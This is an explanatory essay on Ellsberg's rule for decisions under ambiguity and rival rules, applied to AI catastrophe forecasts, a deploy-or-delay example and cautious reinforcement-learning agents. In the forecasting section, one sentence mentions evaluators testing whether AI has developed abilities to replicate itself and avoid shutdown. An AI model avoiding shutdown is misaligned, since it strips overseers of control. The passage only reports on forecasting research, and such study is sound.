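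For Nehring that reason is robustness, which he illustrates with a version of Pascal's wager. More than 20 faiths, each with a jealous god, are supported by equal evidence. A secular life is worth −10 if any of the gods exists and 0 if none does. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if none does. A faith therefore beats the secular life only if its god has a probability of at least 5%, and more than 20 gods cannot all be that probable. Choosing a faith at random is worse than the secular life whether or not a god exists. Nehring concludes that choosing any particular faith would rest on an arbitrarily inflated hope, and that the secular life is the robust choice.

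Ellsberg's rule gives the same answer for every ρ if the best estimate treats the gods alike. But the rule scores each act separately, so it would give the same answer if only one faith were available. Nehring's argument depends on the full set of options, and he accepts that a robust choice can change when unchosen options are removed. Many theorists would consider that a worse inconsistency than violating the sure-thing principle.

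### The pull of the familiar

Ellsberg conceded that his rule favours existing practice over innovation. People usually feel that they know the odds of what they already do, even when those odds are poor. A new course of action depends on different events, about which they have little evidence. Its best-estimate expected value may be as high as that of existing practice, but its worst-case value is likely to be lower. Ellsberg thought this property of the rule "may recommend it to some, discredit it with others".

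In a constructed example, an existing programme has a best-estimate value of 5 and a worst-case value of 4.5, while a proposed replacement has values of 7 and 2. The replacement scores higher only if ρ is above about 0.56. If the managers examine the existing programme as sceptically as the new one and find that its worst-case value is 2.5 rather than 4.5, the threshold falls to 0.2.

So part of the lean toward the status quo may come from examining the two courses unequally. Ellsberg remarked that confidence in familiar odds may be self-deceptive and ignore "some treacherous possibilities". The formula itself doesn't refer to the status quo, and it penalizes staying put when the present course is the more ambiguous one. But people tend to list the dangers of a proposal more diligently than the dangers of carrying on, and someone using the rule has to correct for that deliberately.

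### Maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model

The main rivals to Ellsberg's rule differ in what the decision-maker must supply. In a hypothetical case, a decision-maker has two models of how a project might turn out. She gives model 1 a probability of 80% and model 2 a probability of 20%, and regards both models and all their mixtures as plausible. The "Model 1" and "Model 2" columns show each act's expected value under that model.

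| Act | Model 1 | Model 2 | Best estimate | Ellsberg, ρ = 1/2 | Maxmin | Alpha-maxmin, α = 1/4 | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, needs only the plausible set. With these inputs it ranks P and Q equally, although the evidence strongly favours P. Ellsberg had already objected that using the worst case alone ignores probability judgements that evidence supports. Defenders of maxmin can answer that Gilboa and Schmeidler's set comes from a person's choices and need not contain every distribution the evidence allows. If the set is the one shrunk toward the best estimate, maxmin ranks the acts exactly as Ellsberg's rule does.

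The disagreement matters when an analyst must derive the set from the evidence. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2004), in *Decision making with imprecise probabilistic information*, use global warming as an example. If a government applied maxmin to every hypothesis that scientists had not ruled out, the evidence alone would determine its policy, which would be conservative. With a weight like Ellsberg's, two societies could accept the same science and reasonably choose different policies because one dislikes imprecision more.

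Alpha-maxmin is Hurwicz's 1951 rule, with a weight of α on the highest expected value. Unlike maxmin, it gives some weight to the best case, but it still ties P with Q because it has no best estimate. That makes it suitable when nothing in the evidence favours one distribution over another. Even then, the weight on the best case can give odd results. In Nehring's wager, if every distribution over the gods is plausible, alpha-maxmin recommends a particular faith over the secular life when α exceeds 0.1, because each faith's highest expected value comes from the distribution in which its own god is certain to exist.

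In the smooth model, developed by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, the decision-maker gives every plausible distribution a probability instead of singling out the worst case. They work out the act's expected utility under each distribution, transform those values with a curve that flattens as it rises, average the results using those probabilities, and convert the average back to the original scale. The table uses a square root curve. For act P the average is 0.8 × √10 + 0.2 × 0, or about 2.53, and squaring it gives 6.4. A straight line would give the best-estimate value of 8, and a more sharply bending curve would give a lower score.

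In this case the smooth model selects P and Ellsberg's rule selects R. The gap widens as model 2 becomes less probable. If its probability falls to 1%, P has a smooth score of 9.8, but its Ellsberg index is only 4.95, just below R's 5. If the decision-maker then rules out model 2, P's index jumps to 10. A recommendation can therefore depend on whether one remote model counts as plausible. A careful user would raise ρ as model 2 became less credible, which would make the jump smaller, but the formula doesn't specify by how much.

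The smooth model behaves gradually, but the decision-maker must supply far more information, including a probability for each distribution and a whole curve in place of the single number ρ. Someone who does not trust their probabilities for events may trust their probabilities for distributions even less. Ellsberg used weights on distributions only to form the best estimate, and used ρ to account for the remaining doubt.

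All of these rules violate the sure-thing principle, because any complete ranking that reproduces the majority's choices must violate it. Preferences can therefore reverse when a person learns more under maxmin and the smooth model, as they can under Ellsberg's rule.

### Axioms for the blend

Ellsberg offered his formula as the simplest one that fitted his reasoning and did not derive it from axioms. Others have since derived it, and Zappia credits Eichberger and Kelsey with doing so in *E-Capacities and the Ellsberg Paradox* (1999). The paper uses non-additive probabilities, which are weights on events that need not add up to 1. In the urn with ρ = 1/4, a bet on black scores 1/12 of the prize and a bet against black scores 5/12. These fractions are the weights on the two events, and they add up to only 1/2.

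Gajdos and colleagues came closer to Ellsberg's own terms in 2004. In their theory, people rank pairs, each consisting of an act and the information available about it. The information is a set of distributions plus one reference distribution, which serves as the best estimate. Their main axiom is that people prefer an act under more precise information to the same act under less precise information. They apply it only when the reference distribution is the same. Otherwise, people betting on white would have to prefer an urn known to hold 1 white ball and 99 black ones to an urn of unknown contents, even though the unknown urn is the sensible choice.

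They prove that people who satisfy this axiom and some standard ones rank acts by the worst case over some part of the given set. A stronger version of the axiom yields Ellsberg's index, a weighted average of the expected value on the reference distribution and the worst-case expected value over the full set. They call 1 − ρ, the weight on the worst case, a degree of pessimism.

*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) drops the 2004 theory's reference distribution. People learn only that the true distribution lies in a certain set. Under extra axioms, they behave as if they had found the centre of the set, shrunk the set toward it, and applied maxmin to the result. This has the form of Ellsberg's rule, but the best estimate must be the centre. If forecasts of a drug trial's success run from 20% to 70%, the centre is 45%, even if the better forecasters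 are all near 20%. The 2004 theory supports Ellsberg's rule more fully because it allows a best estimate away from the centre.

### Describing choices and justifying them

These theorems show that a person who uses the blend follows a definite set of principles, which an experimenter can test one by one. They do less to show that anyone *should* use it. One of the axioms is aversion to imprecision, and a critic who considers that aversion a mistake will reject both the axiom and the formula. Nehring objects more broadly that a representation theorem redescribes a class of choices in compact mathematics, and that the reasons behind those choices cannot be formally inferred from them. The same bets on urns could come from a preference for some sources of risk over others, or from a failure to use probabilities coherently.

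Experiments have a similar limit, because many people can share a mistaken preference. Raiffa's classes are more informative on this point because the students changed their offers after hearing an argument. This shows that people will give up their caution when a coin flip can remove the ambiguity, but not whether they would keep it after an equally careful argument when no such hedge exists.

Ellsberg's case against Savage's axioms rests on the thoughtful people who persisted in violating them. In his thesis, as Zappia reports, he allowed that the axioms were "eminently reasonable" but denied that they were "uniquely reasonable". The same standard creates a problem for his rule, which reduces to expected utility when the odds are known and so rules out the answers that many people give to Allais's gambles. Some of them stand by those answers after reflection. The philosopher Isaac Levi,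 introducing Ellsberg's thesis, notes that Ellsberg acknowledged the problem and made some suggestions but left it unsettled. If persistence after reflection excuses violating the sure-thing principle in the urn, a supporter of the rule has to explain why it doesn't when the odds are known.

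## Applying the rule to decisions about AI

### Forecasts that conflict

Ellsberg thought ambiguity was especially likely to be high when experts disagree, and they disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a group of sceptics who put the probability at 0.001 and a group of people concerned about AI who put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher.

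These figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They are the median answers of a sceptical group and a concerned group, each of 11 people, collected in April and May 2023. Participants were asked whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, starting by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. All the concerned participants were experts in the field, suggested by staff at the study's funder and by members of the effective altruism movement. The researchers picked the groups because they disagreed strongly, so the gap does not measure how far experts in general disagree.

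The gap also remained after eight weeks of reading and discussion. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The researchers looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, might narrow the gap. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The groups were much closer on the probability of a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

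Newer forecasts also leave plenty of doubt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe this century would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the event is less extreme and each forecast assumes a particular speed of progress. The experts disagreed, among other things, about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures in time.

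### Belief and plausibility

Lohn argues that a single probability doesn't show how much of an estimate rests on ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you would estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. But you know of a star on only one of the six sides, so the support from your evidence, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had seen every side, the probability, Belief and Plausibility would all be equal.

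Lohn splits an expert's view of a catastrophe into certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is the first certainty divided by the sum of the two certainties, so it leaves out the ignorance. A forecast of 0.25 could therefore mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance. It could also mean 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, in which case the Plausibility of catastrophe (certainty for plus ignorance) is 0.997. To tell these apart, Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, as two separate questions.

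Combining experts' answers is harder than collecting them. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If they assign it to no catastrophe, one standard formula gives 0.042 for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming.

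Lohn aims to describe and communicate risk, so the brief offers no rule for choosing an act. Ellsberg's rule can supply one for the die. Belief and Plausibility are the ends of the plausible set, so a bet that pays 1 on a star has a best-estimate value of 1/3 and a worst-case value of 1/6. With ρ = 1/2, the rule averages these values to give an index of 1/4. Treating Belief and Plausibility as the ends of the plausible set can fail for AI forecasts, because they are not always limits on a probability when the evidence conflicts.

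### Deploy or delay

In a hypothetical case, a developer can deploy a powerful AI system now or delay it for more safety work. Deploying now leads to a catastrophe with probability p. A catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe deployment 100, so deploying now has an expected value of 100(1 − p). Delay halves the risk but lowers the value of a safe deployment to 96, so its expected value is 96(1 − p/2). The developer's best estimate of p is 0.02. For illustration, the plausible set uses the two groups' figures and runs from 0.001 to 0.25.

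On the best estimate, deploying is worth 98 and delaying 95.04. In the worst case, deploying is worth 75 and delaying 84. The index is 75 + 23ρ for deploying and 84 + 11.04ρ for delaying, so delaying has the higher index if ρ is below about 0.75. The table also shows two other plausible sets, with the best-estimate values unchanged.

| Plausible set | Worst case, deploy | Worst case, delay | Delay wins if |
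|---|---|---|---|
| p from 0.001 to 0.25 | 75 | 84 | ρ is below about 0.75 |
| p from 0.001 to 0.10 | 90 | 91.2 | ρ is below about 0.29 |
| p from 0.001 to 0.25, plus a model in which delay backfires | 75 | 67.2 | never |

In the added model, a less careful rival deploys first, and delay leads to a 30% risk of catastrophe. Delay is then worth 96 × 0.7 = 67.2. Deploying is still worth at least 75, so it is better at every ρ. Adding one more model could therefore reverse the answer even if the developer had chosen ρ carefully.

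Widening the set has a large effect in the other direction. If the developer used the Plausibility of 0.997 from Lohn's example as the upper limit on p, delay would score higher for any ρ below about 0.94.

The best estimate matters just as much. Deploying has the higher expected value only if p is below about 0.077. If the best estimate is the simple average of 0.001 and 0.25, about 0.126, the rule would favour delay at every ρ in the first row. If it is the geometric mean, about 0.016, deploying has the higher expected value. The developer therefore has to justify a way of combining the forecasts before arguing about how far to trust the result.

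Whoever lists the models also has a lot of influence. A developer eager to deploy has more motive to search for ways delay could backfire than for ways deployment could go wrong.

### Safeguards that may be unnecessary or insufficient

Caution about ambiguity does not always favour safety measures. Suppose a donor can fund either a small project certain to do 1 unit of good or a safeguard against a catastrophe. Avoiding the catastrophe is worth 100 units.

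First suppose the safeguard is sure to work but may be unnecessary. It gives 100 whether or not it is needed. The small project gives 1 if the catastrophe comes and 101 if it doesn't. If the donor's best estimate of the catastrophe's chance is 1%, both options have an expected value of 100. But if any chance from 0 to 2% is plausible, the small project has a worst-case expected value of 99, so a donor with any ρ below 1 chooses the safeguard.

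Now suppose the catastrophe is certain without the safeguard, but the safeguard may fail. The safeguard gives 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, while the small project gives 1 either way. If the best estimate of the chance that the safeguard works is 1%, both options have an expected value of 1. If the plausible range is again 0 to 2%, the safeguard's worst-case expected value is 0, so a donor with any ρ below 1 chooses the small project.

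In each case, the rule penalises the option whose value depends on the doubtful probability. Many AI safety measures could prove unnecessary or insufficient, so caution about ambiguity does not consistently favour or oppose them. The developer's delay does well in the first row of the table because it is certain to halve the risk. If delay might leave the risk unchanged, its worst-case value would drop to 96 × 0.75 = 72, and deploying would score higher at every ρ, even without a rival.

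### What other methods would choose

The simplest alternative is to act on the best estimate. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, quote the philosopher John Broome, who tells climate policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values" and keep to expected value theory. A developer who followed this advice would deploy in all three versions of the case, even with a remote model added. Mogensen and Thorstad object that an act can be best on a guess but terrible under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Here deploying could be worth 9 less than delaying, if p is 0.25, while delaying could be worth at most about 4 less than deploying, if p is 0.001. A developer following Broome would ignore that difference unless it changed the best estimate.

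In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein starts from the opposite extreme, asking when regulators who cannot assign probabilities should use the minimax rule, which he calls maximin. He argues that it makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and little is lost by being cautious. AI is one of his examples, and he warns that eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that paid to remove every potential catastrophe of unknown probability might have no money left to address lesser disasters with a 90% chance of happening. He still supports strong measures against a possible catastrophe when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and accepts that some may prove excessive.

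Maximin cannot decide the developer's case, because both acts can end in catastrophe. Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for situations like this one, where only the range of a probability is known. He suggests checking whether one option is better across the whole range, but here the better option changes at p = 0.077. His comparison of the possible gains and losses from caution favours delay in the first version, where delay gains up to 9 and loses up to 4. If p cannot exceed 0.10, delay gains at most 1.2, and the argument for it is much weaker. If delay could backfire, it has the lower worst-case value, and this argument no longer supports it.

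Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, the rule of choosing the act that is good enough under the largest share of the plausible distributions. They compare it to approval voting, in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. One attraction of robust satisficing is that an extreme distribution counts no more than any other. They criticise maxmin expected utility and Hurwicz's rule for giving extreme distributions too much weight. Ellsberg's index gives them less weight than maxmin does, but still enough to reverse the developer's choice when delay might backfire.

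Suppose the developer considers 90 good enough. Deploying reaches that value if p is at most 0.10, and delaying reaches it if p is at most 0.125, so the method favors delaying in the first version. If the developer requires 95, the method favors deploying, which meets the standard up to p = 0.05, while delaying meets it only up to about 0.02. Adding one model in which delay backfires would probably change neither answer. With a standard of 90 and p capped at 0.10, both acts are always good enough, so the method favors neither.

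Robust satisficing therefore replaces the choice of ρ with the choice of a standard. It also needs a way to measure shares of the plausible set, and Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this brings back the probabilities that people said they could not supply. The choice of measure can change the decision under a related rule, which picks the act that is *best* under the most distributions. Delay is best over about 70% of the developer's range if equal steps in p count equally, but deploying is best over about 79% of it if equal ratios count equally.

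Robert Lempert, who works at RAND as Ellsberg once did, would spend less effort on scoring the two acts and more on improving them. He argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) that analysis based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the models or the value of outcomes. He favours learning, using many models, and finding plans that hold up across those models.

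In Lempert's method, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, analysts simulate each plan in many possible futures and measure how far it falls short of the best plan in each one. They then find the conditions in which the plan does badly and use them to design better plans. In a 2000 study of climate policy, Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a mixture of the two under 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

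In the first version of the developer's case, delay falls short by at most 4 and deploying by up to 9, so delay looks more robust. In the version with a rival, delay falls short by at least 7.8 in the new model. An analyst using Lempert's method would respond by looking for a third plan, such as delaying but keeping the system ready to deploy if the rival gets close. Ellsberg's rule could be used to score that plan, but applying the rule would not lead an analyst to look for it.

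### AI systems that choose cautiously

Engineers can also design AI systems to choose cautiously under ambiguity. Some methods in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring the most reward, resemble Ellsberg's rule but don't use his exact index.

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that learn from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. Such records usually fit many models of how the world responds to actions. The authors score a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by

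(1 − λ) × average return over all models + λ × average return over the worst share of models.

The weight λ (lambda) plays the same role as 1 − ρ, and the designer chooses what share of the worst models to average over, for instance the worst 5%, whereas Ellsberg uses the single worst distribution. Suppose a policy returns 10 in 99 equally likely models and −10 in the last one. Its average is 9.8, its average over the worst five models is 6, and its minimum is −10. With equal weights, its soft-robust score is 7.9, while its Ellsberg index is −0.1 if all 100 models are plausible. A safe policy that always returns 5 would therefore rank below it under the soft-robust objective but above it under Ellsberg's.

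Like the smooth model, the soft-robust score is less sensitive to one strange model but requires a probability for every model. Lobo and colleagues also prove that their score equals the lowest average return over a limited set of ways to weight the models, much as Ellsberg's index equals a worst case over a shrunken set.

The experiments were small simulations. In one, a system chose pesticides using 300 observations of a pest population. The policy designed for the average model earned the most on average but had a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. The soft-robust methods gave better combinations of average and bad-case returns than earlier methods. In a simulation of cancer treatment, raising λ improved the bad-case returns on the models used for training, but not consistently on new models.

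In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built agents that consider only the worst case when they face uncertainty they cannot assign probabilities to. The agents are based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents in a world too complex for them to model fully. Its method of updating keeps agents from reversing their choices when they learn something new, because they continue to count the value of possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.

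In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms, one of which paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. The world was either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that started with a definite probability and maximised expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent lost compared with the best possible choices.

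| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a badly misinformed Bayesian agent but no better than a well-informed one. When the world was almost certainly safe, its caution made it miss nearly all the extra reward from the better arm.

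The misinformed agent is a weak baseline. The regret figures imply that the trap went off about once in 100 pulls, so the higher-reward arm was worth about 0.7 per pull in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, while the other arm was worth 0.3 in both. A Bayesian agent would therefore have avoided the trap if it had initially given a risky world more than about a 4% chance.

By the same arithmetic, if an agent using Ellsberg's index had a best estimate of 1% for the probability of a risky world but considered every probability plausible, it would also avoid the better-paying arm unless its ρ was above about 0.97. With ρ = 1/2, it would choose that arm only if it could rule out probabilities above 7%.
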